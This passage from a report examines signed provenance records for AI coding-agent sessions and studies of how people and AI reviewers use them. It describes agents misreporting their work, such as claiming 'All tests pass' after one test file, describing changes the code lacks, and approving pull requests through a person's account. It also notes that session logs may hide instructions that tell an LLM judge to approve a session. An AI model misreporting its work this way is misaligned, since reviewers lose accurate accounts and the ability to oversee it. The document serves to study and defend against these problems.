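Dana's colleague needs these two events to check "All tests pass". The format doesn't guarantee that a log will include them, because a log with a single event of any type is valid. Kainan and Hershman ask for logs to be as complete as the agent's software can make them, but even in their sample log, the agent opens a file of development guidelines and no later event gives the file's contents.

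The signed statement for the date fix could look like this:

```
{
  "_type": "(in-toto Statement v1)",
  "subject": [
    {
      "uri": "(address of the commit)",
      "digest": {
        "gitCommit": "e5d81c07a94b3f26d0c7719e4ab8523f60d19c7e"
      }
    }
  ],
  "predicateType": "(Agentic Process Evidence v0.1)",
  "predicate": {
    "processType": "code-development",
    "providers": [
      {
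        "harness": { "name": "coding-agent", "version": "2.4.0" },
        "languageModels": [ { "resolved": "example/model-1" } ]
      }
    ],
    "sessionsLogs": [
      {
        "uri": "(address of the session log)",
        "digest": {
          "sha256": "4be19c07d2a3f5608e7b1d94c6f0a2835de7410bb9c86f23a5d01e7c94f8b36a"
        }
      }
    ],
    "tools": [ { "name": "Edit" }, { "name": "Bash" } ],
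    "intents": [ "Accept dates that put the day first" ],
    "result": "COMPLETED",
    "owner": "dana@example.com",
    "reviewers": [ "dana@example.com" ],
    "startTimestamp": "2026-12-01T10:03:00Z",
    "endTimestamp": "2026-12-01T10:12:00Z"
  },
  "createdAt": "2026-12-01T10:12:20Z",
  "createdBy": "agent-runtime-tool"
}
```

The requirements vary with the kind of work. These are the main fields for a commit that a developer makes with an agent's help:

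| Field in the statement | What it contains | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The commit's address and ID | Yes |
| `providers` | The agent's software, and optionally the agent and models | Yes |
| `sessionsLogs` | The address and digest of each session log | Yes |
| `tools` | The tools that the sessions used | No |
| `contextArtifacts` | Policies and guidelines that the agent received, with optional digests | No |
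| `custom` | Extra details, such as the task and the commit that the work started from | No |
| `result` | How the work ended | Yes |
| `owner` | The person accountable for the commit | Yes |
| `reviewers` | The people who oversaw the work | Yes |

`COMPLETED` means only that the commit is ready for review. The statement has no standard field for test results, so the colleague still has to open the log to see which tests ran.

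The `reviewers` field also doesn't show that a second person reviewed this kind of work, because Kainan and Hershman define the reviewer as the developer who made the commit. This is why Dana appears twice. A rule that only required a reviewer would accept her review of her own change. When an agent works alone, the field is absent, so the same rule would block the merge.

In this design, an agent's review also gets a separate statement, with the verdict as its result and the review session's log attached. At Bashi AI, where agents approved pull requests through the technical lead's account, such statements could have shown which sessions submitted the approvals. They wouldn't have shown whether the lead had decided before telling an agent to submit the approval, unless the log contained that instruction.

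### What happens when Dana commits

The design divides the work between software on the agent's side, a registry that stores the files, and a gate that decides whether a change may proceed. For the date fix, the order of events would be:

1. While the agent works, a recording program captures the prompts, messages, tool calls and results. It can receive them from hooks in the agent's software, read the software's own transcript, or sit on the connection that carries the model and tool calls.
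2. Dana or the agent commits the fix, which gives the commit its ID.
3. The recording program uploads the log of every session that edited the committed code.
4. It computes a digest of each log, fills in the statement, signs it and uploads it too.
5. When someone proposes to merge the commit, the gate asks the registry for the matching statement. It checks the signature, the commit's ID and the digest of every log.
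6. The gate applies the project's own rules, then allows the merge, blocks it or asks a person to look.

On GitHub, the gate could be a required status check, an automated test that has to pass before anyone can merge. Kainan and Hershman point out that GitHub also accepts a required check that reports "skipped" or "neutral", so the gate has to report a failure when it can't find a statement.

A program can check some rules by comparing fields, such as whether the model is on an approved list. Other rules require interpreting the log. A team could use a language model to check whether the commit message describes the tests accurately, and a good one would detect that Dana's agent had run only one test file. The verdict would go into another signed statement, along with the model's name and the rules it applied. That signature would show which verdict the model gave, but the verdict could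 still be wrong.

The registry also allows searches in the opposite direction. Suppose a security firm discovers that a tool used by many agents contained malicious code. A team could list the sessions that called the tool, find the statements that cite those sessions' logs, and get the IDs of the affected commits. With co-author lines, it could find only the commits by a particular product, and only where nobody had removed the line.

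Squash merging complicates the fifth step. Kainan and Hershman suggest that the statement should name the commit on the main branch, because developers rewrite their local commits so often. But a squash creates that commit during the merge, so a gate can't check a statement about it beforehand. Dana's team could check one statement before the merge and produce another for the new commit afterwards, or put a second gate before the software reaches users. The design allows either, since it lets a log support several statements, but the team would also need to check the link between the two commits.

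Kainan and Hershman describe a design but report no deployment. Their sample files are illustrations, so there is no evidence yet of how often the recorder misses a session, how much work the gate creates, or how well a model judges the logs. Both work for JFrog, which sells the kind of registry the design needs, and their sample statement stores its logs in a JFrog product. The in-toto format is open, and another company could supply the registry, but JFrog would benefit if projects required a signed statement for every agent commit.

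### An IETF draft for whole conversations

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for recording agents' conversations. It was first submitted in February and revised on 31 August as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anybody can submit a draft, and this one isn't an adopted standard.

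Their record contains the conversation itself, with separate entries for messages, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and other events. Programs could translate the logs of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other agents into this format, so a reader wouldn't need a different tool for each vendor. The signature covers the whole record, but the two can be stored separately.

Dana's record could therefore include "14 passed" in a standard place, but its link to her commit would be weaker. The draft's field for a Git commit is optional and is meant to show the state of the code during the session. For the date fix, the field would naturally hold the parent commit, from before the agent changed anything. A recording program could add the new commit's ID, but the format doesn't require it. Agentic Process Evidence handles this better by making the resulting commit the subject of the statement.

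The draft also has a section for tracing lines of code to conversations, structured much like Agent Trace. Birkholz and colleagues say they haven't yet tested this part on real session data.

Alongside the record, the signed file has a short summary with the session's ID, the agent's vendor and the times, so that software can search many records without opening each one. The signature doesn't cover this summary. Someone could change the vendor in it and the signature would still verify, so a program has to compare the summary with the signed record before relying on it.

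Signing whole conversations also raises a privacy problem, because tool outputs can contain passwords or customers' data. If a company removes a password after signing, the record no longer matches its signature. So the program has to remove such data before signing, and the colleague has to trust that it removed only what it should have. For personal data that a company must eventually delete, Birkholz and colleagues suggest keeping the digests without the content. The company could then confirm that a copy from elsewhere matches the original, but the digests alone wouldn't show what the agent did.

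They also warn that a record may contain malicious instructions that take effect when another AI reads it. This matters for JFrog's gate if a language model judges the logs. A web page that tricked Dana's agent could also include instructions for that model, for example to approve the session.

### Records signed on the developer's computer

A simpler open-source tool, agentdiff, already signs records of agents' edits. Hooks in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and several other agents report each edit, and a Git hook combines the reports into a record when the developer commits. For the date fix, the record would contain:

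- the agent's name and model, the session's ID and the time
- about the first 100 characters of Dana's prompt
- the file `parser.py` and the lines that the agent wrote

The record may also include the agent's stated purpose, the files it read and a "trust" score. These details come from the agent or from a script. A signature on a trust score of 92 would show that nobody had changed the number since signing, but not that the score was accurate.

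agentdiff doesn't list tool outputs among the things it records. Dana's colleague could use it to find out which agent wrote line 46, and would have a session ID to look for, but not the evidence that only 14 tests ran.

Signing is optional, and a developer has to create a key first. By default, `agentdiff verify` warns about an unsigned record and continues, but in strict mode it stops. A project can also require a signature on every record.

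The private key is an ordinary file in the developer's home folder, so Dana's agent could use it to sign a false record unless a sandbox prevents this. Teammates could still detect an edit by somebody without the key, such as a person who changed the shared copy on GitHub. The claim in the tool's documentation that "provenance proves, detection guesses" is too strong for a record that the agent may be able to forge.

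### Signatures that only the provider can check

Some AI companies sign parts of their models' output for a different purpose. An agent's software sends the earlier conversation back to the model with each new request, and the signature lets the provider check that nobody has altered the model's reasoning in between. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared four providers' documentation as of May 2026.

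| Provider | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Blocks of the model's reasoning |
| Google | Reasoning and tool calls |
| OpenAI | Neither; it can check that a tool call has the right structure |
| Amazon Bedrock | No individual tool calls; it keeps an audit log |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro rejects a request if a required signature is missing. Anthropic's signatures also work when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

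These signatures have an advantage over the other schemes because the provider makes them on its own servers, and neither Dana nor her agent has the key. But only the provider can check them, so if Dana's session log contained Anthropic's signature on a block of reasoning, her colleague could not confirm that it was genuine. Ansari describes a stronger form of signature that outsiders could check, but no provider in the comparison offered it.

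Even that stronger form wouldn't verify the most useful part of Dana's log, the line "14 passed". A provider's signature could show that the model generated the tool call for `test_dates.py`, but the tests ran on Dana's laptop, so the provider couldn't vouch for the result.

| Scheme | What the signature covers | Does it identify the resulting commit? | Does it cover tool outputs? | Who can check it? |
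|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Process Evidence | A statement with a digest of each log | Yes | Yes, if the log contains them | Anyone with the public key and access to the logs |
| IETF draft | The whole conversation record | Only if the recorder adds it | Yes, if the record contains them | Anyone with the public key and the record |
| agentdiff | A short record of edits | Yes | No | Anyone who can read the repository |
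| Provider signatures | Reasoning and, at Google, tool calls | No | No | The provider |

### How a false record gets a valid signature

Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show whether the record includes every relevant fact or whether its claims are true. Birkholz and colleagues write that nobody can detect changes made before the signing. But in their slides for an IETF meeting, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, they overstated what signing provides, advertising "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior".

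Putting the record on a blockchain, a public database that no single operator can rewrite, doesn't solve this either. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (Santos, 2026) presents a tool that saves a digest of each prompt and code change on a blockchain, and reports a small trial with 14 entries on a test network. According to the paper, the entries show that a record existed by a certain time, which key submitted it, and whether anyone has since changed, reordered or deleted it. They don't show that the prompt was real or that the software built successfully, because the operator could have invented the record before submitting it.

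If the recorder copies a log file from Dana's laptop, she could first change "14 passed" to "212 passed". She could also replace the test program with a script that always prints "212 passed". The agent would treat the output as real, the recorder would copy it accurately, and every digest and signature would be valid. False entries are a practical concern, since investigators have already found spoofed tool calls in agents' transcripts.

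Leaving something out of the record can be easier than inventing it. A recorder captures only the sessions that reach it, so an agent that Dana runs without the hooks would be missing from the statement. The rules also allow some omissions. Kainan and Hershman count only sessions that edited the committed code, so the statement, like Entire's checkpoints, would leave out an abandoned attempt that had exposed a problem.

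A gate that blocks commits without a statement catches some of these omissions, but it also blocks code that people write themselves unless the project makes an exception. All four uses that Kainan and Hershman describe involve an agent, so none covers handwritten code. If the project exempts handwritten code, Dana can turn off the recorder and present the agent's work as her own, and the project again relies on what she discloses.

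An early timestamp from somebody else makes fabrication harder. The times in a signed record come from the signer, so Dana could write a convincing log a year later, after the date fix had caused damage, and backdate it to the day of the commit. She could also disown a genuine record by claiming that a thief had used her key. An independent log of signatures would show when each record arrived, which would expose the backdating and weaken the claim of theft. Dana would then have to have a false record ready within seconds or minutes of the commit, before she knew what an investigator might ask. A blockchain can provide such timestamps, but for anyone who only needs the time, Santos recommends existing services such as Sigstore's Rekor, which are free and more mature.

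*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), another IETF draft, builds on this division of roles. The company that operates the agent issues the signed record, and an independent custodian keeps the log. This prevents the company from quietly replacing a record later, but the custodian still depends on the company for the record's contents.

### Why it matters who records and who signs

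The same signature can be strong or weak evidence, depending on who could have changed the record before the signing.

| Who records and signs | How the record could still be false | Whom the colleague has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A program that the agent can control | The agent rewrites the log and signs it | The agent, and Dana |
| A protected program on Dana's laptop | Dana changes the program or gives it false output | Dana |
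| A server that her company places between the laptop and the model | The laptop sends false tool outputs, or some calls bypass the server | The company, and Dana for the outputs |
| The platform that runs a cloud agent | A program in the agent's environment prints a false result | The platform, and the programs that the agent ran |

Kainan and Hershman want both the log and the signing key kept out of reach of the agent's tools. This protects against an agent that follows malicious instructions from a web page, and may be enough for a company that trusts its developers and manages their laptops. Birkholz and colleagues similarly warn that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. Their format has a separate field for the program that made the record, so a reader can at least see whether that program was supposed to be independent of the agent.

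An open-source project has a harder problem, because it doesn't control its contributors' computers. If Dana sends the date fix to someone else's project, the maintainers have no reason to believe her recorder is unmodified. A protected key on her laptop would stop her agent from forging the log, but it wouldn't stop Dana from doing so. The maintainers could accept records only from cloud platforms they trust, but many contributors who use local agents then couldn't provide one.

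A cloud platform's log is harder to falsify because neither Dana nor the agent can edit it. If the agent installed a fake test program, the platform would still record the false results, but the log might also contain the installation command, which the colleague could find. On her own laptop, Dana could have installed the program a week earlier, and the session log would not contain that command.

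The project's own test server is a more reliable source for test results, since a fake program on Dana's laptop wouldn't affect it. The server can sign a statement of its result, and the gate can require that statement as well as the one about the session. The colleague would still have to rely on whoever recorded the session for an accurate copy of the prompt.

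## Do reviewers use the session, and does it help them?

No one seems to have published how often people open any agent's session log from a pull request, though GitHub could count this for Copilot because the logs are on its own servers. The available evidence is less direct. It covers the amount of review that agents' pull requests get, what reviewers say they look for, and how people and AI reviewers behave when researchers show them the prompt or the whole session.

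### How much review agents' pull requests get

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that agents opened in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars.

| Who left review comments | Share of agents' pull requests |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 61.4% |
| Only AI agents | 22.7% |
| People, with or without agents | 15.9% |

The researchers could see only comments, so a maintainer who read the code, followed the session link and approved the change without commenting would fall in the first row. Humans did read some of that 61.4%, but nobody knows how much.

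People don't seem to neglect agents' pull requests more than human ones. In repositories with both, people commented on 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. But 25.9% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human ones.

Instructions in pull request comments and reviews can start new agent sessions. In *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of Copilot cloud sessions, developers started 29.5% of the sessions by methods such as mentioning Copilot in a pull request comment, and another 12.8% from a review. Anyone reading the pull request can see these prompts without opening a log. But the final code then comes from several sessions, so a link to the first one leaves out the later changes.

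*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 50.2% of agents' pull requests had no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human ones. Most often, the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the one who had invoked the agent. That person is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is checking their own work if the agent is a tool. Either way, they already know what they asked for, so a session link would help a second reviewer much more. Many of these pull requests have no second reviewer.

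*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 merged agent pull requests (22%). An approval without comments is weak evidence that a person read anything, especially where agents submit approvals through a person's account, as they did at Bashi AI.

### What reviewers say they want

For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 developers from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Among other things, they asked the developers what they require before starting a detailed review of such a pull request.

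| Requirement | Share who selected it |
|---|---|
| The tests pass first | 66.5% |
| The description makes the intent clear | 56.9% |
| A known person will maintain the code | 41.8% |
| Somebody explicitly takes ownership | 32.2% |
| The same as for human work | 19.2% |

The most common reason for putting off a review was a vague or generic AI-written description, which 64.9% selected.

Few respondents asked for prompts or session records. When the researchers invited them to propose one new rule for their team, only 16 of the 171 usable answers (9.4%) fell into the group that includes documenting the prompt or the agent's workflow, along with other ideas such as updating the agent's instruction file after a review. In a third of the answers, respondents asked for evidence suited to the kind of change, such as a rollback plan for a database migration.

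A session record could still be useful to these reviewers. Many said they ask contributors for test runs, logs and the reasons for a change, and a record contains some of each. But they also wanted to know whether the contributor understood the code. One wrote, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output". The session for the date fix would show that the agent ran only 14 tests, but not whether Dana had noticed this or could explain the parser.

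For this reason Rahman and colleagues suggest that a pull request should have a "stewardship trace" listing what the AI generated, what a person revised, which checks somebody ran, which assumptions are still open and who will maintain the code. A session record could supply much of the first three items, but a person has to state who will maintain the code.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) appears to use the same 239 respondents, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other. In this one, 55.2% said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. The share who would block approval while they still had doubts was 43.9% for AI work and 19.4% for human work. These answers are self-reported, and the low rates of recorded review suggest that practice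 is often less strict.

Lack of time is one likely reason. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) describes a 19,000-line pull request to Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, that a member of the Node.js steering committee had generated with Claude Code. More than 80 developers signed a petition asking the project to ban AI-assisted contributions. A reviewer who already has 19,000 lines to read is unlikely to want to read a raw session log as well.

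### What changes when reviewers see the prompt

Greg Kroah-Hartman defended Linux's AI trailer as a signal to review a patch differently. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a label changes how people review code. They tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners who each reviewed four short Python files. Some passages were labelled with the name of a fictional AI tool, the date and the prompt, although people had written all the code. Each passage was labelled for only some participants, so the researchers could measure the label's effect separately from the quality of the code.

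Participants looked at labelled code for longer, especially when it was complex. On one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. But the distance their eyes jumped between points hardly changed. Those jumps get shorter when people read line by line, so participants had spent more time without reading more closely, though many believed they had been more thorough.

Fourteen of the 32 participants used the prompt in their review. Five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, seven read it as documentation to understand what the code was for, and two did both. One participant who found a mismatch asked whether the author had intended what the code did or what the prompt said. A reviewer of the date fix could likewise use Dana's request to check that the parser accepts 31/12/2026.

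This shows that people will use a prompt when it is in front of them, but not that it helps them find bugs. The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't score who found them. Every label included the prompt, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of the words "AI-generated". The prompts were only a sentence long, far shorter than a typical session record. Khojah and colleagues recommend keeping the prompts outside the code and available on demand, with the full conversation if there were several prompts. A session link does roughly this, although the reviewer has to decide to open it.

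A label without a prompt may have less effect. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Telling them whether an AI or a person had written it made no clear difference, but greater complexity led them to accept more incorrect revisions.

### Descriptions of changes that aren't there

Reviewers who don't open the session depend on the pull request's description, which the agent usually writes. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, gave 23,247 agent pull requests a score for how well the description matched the code:

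score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part compares the length of the description with the size of the change. The file part checks whether the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests, changed. The task part checks whether the wording suits the kind of work. A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch, and 406 pull requests (1.7%) fell below it.

The score is a crude measure. On 600 pull requests the researchers had labelled by hand, it missed 45% of the clear mismatches, and 26% of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms. The true share could therefore differ noticeably from 1.7%.

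The researchers also classified 432 descriptions that were at least partly wrong. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed a change that the code didn't contain. That percentage is a share of the faulty descriptions, not of all agents' pull requests.

Projects accepted 28.3% of the 406 mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, so it may not mean that reviewers notice false descriptions. Copilot opened 234 of the 406, and projects merged only eight of those. Some may have been abandoned drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). Without Copilot, projects accepted 107 of the 172 mismatched pull requests (62%), compared with about 82% of the others, so reviewers either missed many of the mismatches or didn't mind them.

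A reviewer who suspects that a described change is missing can check the code without needing the session. "All tests pass" is harder to check because it describes an action by the agent that leaves no trace in the code. The scoring method would not detect any problem with Dana's description.

### Which of a reviewer's questions the session can answer

*Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven things that reviewers want to know and rates how well a session record provides each. Seven come from Pascarella and colleagues' 2018 study of 900 review discussions. The other four are the change's AI origin, its testing, its impact, and whether the description matches the code.

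| What the reviewer wants to know | What the session offers | Does it answer the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI made this, and from what prompt? | The agent, model and prompt | Directly |
| Have I understood the change? | The agent's explanation before each edit | Partly |
| Why did the author do it this way? | The same explanations | Partly |
| How does it fit with the code around it? | Files the agent read, and search results it never opened | Partly |
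| Would another solution be better? | Edits the agent tried and discarded | Partly |
| Is the change necessary? | Whether the agent saw a failure before its first edit | Partly |
| Did anyone test it? | Checks after the last edit, and their results | Partly |
| What else could it affect? | Whether the agent looked for code that uses what it changed | Partly |
| Does the description match the code? | The agent's claims and its recorded actions | Partly |
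| Should it be several smaller changes? | Edits grouped by their purpose | Partly |
| Does the review need a specialist? | Nothing | Not at all |

"Partly" means the record contains clues the reviewer has to interpret. For the date fix, it shows that 14 tests passed, but the reviewer still has to judge whether those tests cover enough.

Few people would search a whole log for these clues, so Estes and colleagues propose a program that extracts them into a short summary. Each item would cite a numbered step in the session, and a second program would check that the step exists and contains the quoted text. The summary would also keep the agent's statements apart from what its tools returned. For Dana's commit, it might look like this:

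```
Agent's claim:               "All tests pass" [step 16]
Tool output:                 14 passed, from test_dates.py [step 15]
Who wrote the tests:         the project
Edits after the test run:    none
Other test runs:             none recorded
```

A summary that listed only "tests passed" would repeat the agent's exaggeration and make it look like a record. A reviewer who sees the two lines side by side can spot the difference within seconds. It also matters who wrote the tests, because an agent can write a script that checks only what is already sure to pass.

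The ratings come from earlier studies and from the kinds of events that session records contain. Nobody has yet tested the summaries on reviewers. Estes and colleagues plan a trial in which people will see a real agent's change as code alone, with the raw session, or with the extracted evidence. The main outcome will be how often they approve an incorrect change, which the eye-tracking study did not measure.

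### An experiment with AI reviewers

The closest thing to such a trial so far used AI reviewers in place of people. Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether a reviewer finds more problems with the session than without it. They had first looked at public projects that recorded sessions with Entire, but people had left few review comments there, so they built their own test:

1. Coding agents attempted 113 programming tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE. Three models did every task: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. This gave 339 implementations, each with its session record.
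2. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each implementation with a reference solution that the agents hadn't seen. It wrote 882 comments about problems in the agents' code.
3. A separate reviewer, also running GPT-5.6 Sol, examined each implementation without access to the reference solution or those comments. It could inspect the repository and run code.
4. A model judged which of the 882 reference comments the reviewer had also found.

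The main measure was recall, here the share of the reference comments that the reviewer found.

The reviewer used the command-line versions of Codex and Copilot. These two programs and three coding models made six combinations. The recall figures below are averages over all six, and the times and costs are ranges of the six medians.

| What the reviewer used | Recall | Minutes per review | Cost per review |
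|---|---|---|---|
| The code alone | 23.03% | 1.9–2.4 | $0.36–0.56 |
| The code and the full session record | 25.87% | Not reported | Not reported |
| The code first, then the record to challenge its conclusions | 27.08% | 2.6–4.1 | $0.71–1.06 |
| Its own notes from the record | 27.83% | 2.2–3.4 | $0.60–0.91 |
| The request and the agent's messages, without tool calls or outputs | 29.03% | 1.9–2.9 | $0.45–0.60 |
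| An evidence-linked map | 30.35% | 3.2–7.1 | $1.13–2.06 |

Access to the full record helped least. The reviewer's reading commands returned only about 10% of the text, which may be why.

With the evidence-linked map, the reviewer followed a more deliberate procedure. Before looking at the code, it listed facts and questions from the session, cited the step behind each, and kept observations separate from interpretations. For each important question, it had to name a place in the code, an example that might break it, and a check to run. It then ran up to ten checks and also reviewed the code independently of the map.

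### How a session exposed a bug in cattrs

One task shows how a session can lead a reviewer to a problem. It involved cattrs, a Python library that turns plain data, such as a dictionary, into objects with defined types. Developers can register a function, called a hook, to control how cattrs builds a particular type.

The user asked for a way to keep the valid parts of some data when other parts fail to convert. In step eight of the session, the agent decided to write this as a separate code path. It said the new path would still use the existing hooks, so developers' customizations would keep working.

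The AI reviewer turned that statement into a test. It registered a hook that ignores the input and always returns 999, then converted the same data in the old way and the new way:

```
c.register_structure_hook(Inner, lambda value, _: Inner(999))

c.structure({"x": "1"}, Inner)                 # gives Inner(999)
c.partial_structure({"x": "1"}, Inner).value   # gives Inner(1)
```

The second result should also have been 999. The new code had bypassed the hook and converted the "1" directly, which looks correct unless a developer has customized that type. The agent's message suggested what to test, and the test confirmed the bug.

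In another task, the lead came from tool outputs. An agent working on FastAPI, a framework for web services, had failed a test about which setting should take priority. It repaired the code, and all 11 tests in the relevant file passed. Based on this history, the reviewer's map included the question of whether the repair also worked when one group of web addresses was nested inside another. It didn't, because the inner group treated an unset setting as "off", which overrode an outer setting of "on". The output "11 passed" was genuine, like Dana's "14 passed", but no test covered the nested case.

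### Mixed results across the six combinations

The averages conceal large differences between the coding models.

| Who wrote the code | Review program | Code alone | Full record | Messages | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 27.89% | 31.55% | 36.06% | 36.34% |
| GPT-5.5 | Copilot | 26.76% | 33.52% | 37.46% | 38.31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Codex | 26.90% | 28.95% | 30.41% | 36.26% |
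| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Copilot | 23.68% | 29.82% | 31.87% | 33.92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 16.22% | 15.14% | 16.76% | 18.92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Copilot | 16.76% | 16.22% | 21.62% | 18.38% |

The full record raised recall in four combinations and lowered it in the two where GPT-5.6 Sol had written the code. The losses were only two reference comments out of 185 with Codex and one with Copilot, so the record made no practical difference there. In both cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was also the reviewer. Reading its own reasoning may have made it less critical of the code, or the code may have had fewer obvious problems.

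The map's lead over the messages is also uncertain. When Luo and colleagues ran the second row three times, the map and the messages both averaged 36.71%. The map did better on 51 comments that explained why an implementation had failed the benchmark's tests, finding 40.40% of them, compared with 30.81% for the messages and 22.90% for the code alone. But with so few comments, finding a few more or fewer would noticeably change these percentages.

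A map doesn't replace an ordinary review either. For GPT-5.5's code in Codex, both methods produced 71 of the same comments. The map led to 58 more, but the code-only review produced 28 that the map didn't.

### Would people benefit in the same way?

Even for AI reviewers, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the session itself. Every version except the code-only review included the user's request, so some of the improvement may have come from knowing what the code was supposed to do. A short prompt in the pull request would provide that without a session link. The map also required at least 2.8 times as much input as the code-only review. A code-only reviewer allowed to process as much input might have found more problems too.

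Luo and colleagues didn't measure how many of the reviewer's comments were wrong, which would matter to a person who has to check every comment. Across the six combinations, the reviewer wrote about as many comments with the map (1,994) as without it (1,945), so it didn't raise its recall just by commenting more.

The reference comments are another weak point, because a model wrote them. In a test of the method on 100 pull requests by people, the model recovered 81% of the reviewers' comments, but it could see the final merged code, which often included the fix a reviewer had requested. By contrast, a DeepSWE reference solution is a separate attempt at the same task, and some of its differences from the agent's code may be harmless design choices.

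The figures therefore shouldn't be applied to people. An AI reviewer can write a test for each suspicion within minutes, while a tired maintainer may not write any. The way the cattrs reviewer found the bug could carry over to people more easily. A person who read the agent's promise about hooks could have thought of the same test without needing the rest of the log.

The messages-only version is attractive for people because it is short and did nearly as well as the map. But it would fail on the date fix, because it leaves out the tool call and output that show how few tests the agent ran.

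### When more evidence makes a review worse

Finding more problems is only half of a reviewer's job, because someone also has to decide whether to accept the change. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, gave six older or smaller models the work of stronger coding agents and asked them to accept it, reject it or answer "uncertain". They measured two rates:

catch = defective changes rejected ÷ all defective changes

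over-rejection = correct changes rejected ÷ all correct changes

A good reviewer needs a high catch rate and a low over-rejection rate, since a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100% on both. Most of the defects were omissions, which are hard to see in code that looks reasonable. In one case, an agent had to make Django, a web framework, reject any value other than `True` or `False` for a certain setting. It added the check `not in (True, False)` and a test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the new code still accepted 1.

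The smallest model accepted all nine omissions in one set when it saw only the code change. But none of the six reviewers reached its best balance of the two rates with the full session record, and one caught only 17% of omissions even with that record.

Organizing the evidence helped the reviewers catch more defects, but it also made them reject more correct work. Guo and colleagues gave them a summary of the requirements, the changed code and possible omissions, without checking whether those suspicions were right. They then tried adding the results of the official tests, which define whether a change in the benchmark is correct. These are the results for 122 changes:

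| Reviewer | Unchecked summary: catch | Unchecked summary: over-rejection | With official test results: catch | With official test results: over-rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

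The last two columns show what is possible with perfect evidence, which no reviewer of a new change has. The official tests that supplied this evidence also determined the right answers, so a reviewer could get full marks just by reading the test result correctly. Even so, Qwen-2.5 72B rejected nearly half of the correct changes, and some smaller models misread a pass as a failure. The researchers therefore recommend letting a program act on a clear test result without asking a model to interpret it.

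These results are more consistent with the other experiment than they first appear. Raw session records did poorly in both. Luo and colleagues got better results with a structured version, but their reviewer was a stronger model that could run code to check suspected problems, and they didn't count false alarms. Estes and colleagues also cite research by Jain and colleagues on AI systems that choose between several attempts at a fix. Access to the session improved these systems' choices overall, but the agent's reasoning could mislead them.

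Guo and colleagues also tried a system that didn't use the official tests. A model wrote a new test for each change, and the researchers kept the test only if it failed on the original code for the right reason. If no automatic check could decide whether a change was correct, the smallest reviewer decided. The system caught 76% of the defective changes but also rejected 66% of the correct ones.

The generated tests were weak evidence of whether a change was correct. Of the changes that failed a test, 82% were defective, but so were 74% of all the changes in the set. Only 30% of the changes that passed were correct, barely above the 26% a reviewer would get by accepting everything.

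Dana's colleague can get better evidence from the project's test server. But the server can't reveal a case that nobody thought to test, such as a date with a two-digit year. A reviewer would have to think of that case, and could then check the session record to see whether the agent had tried it.
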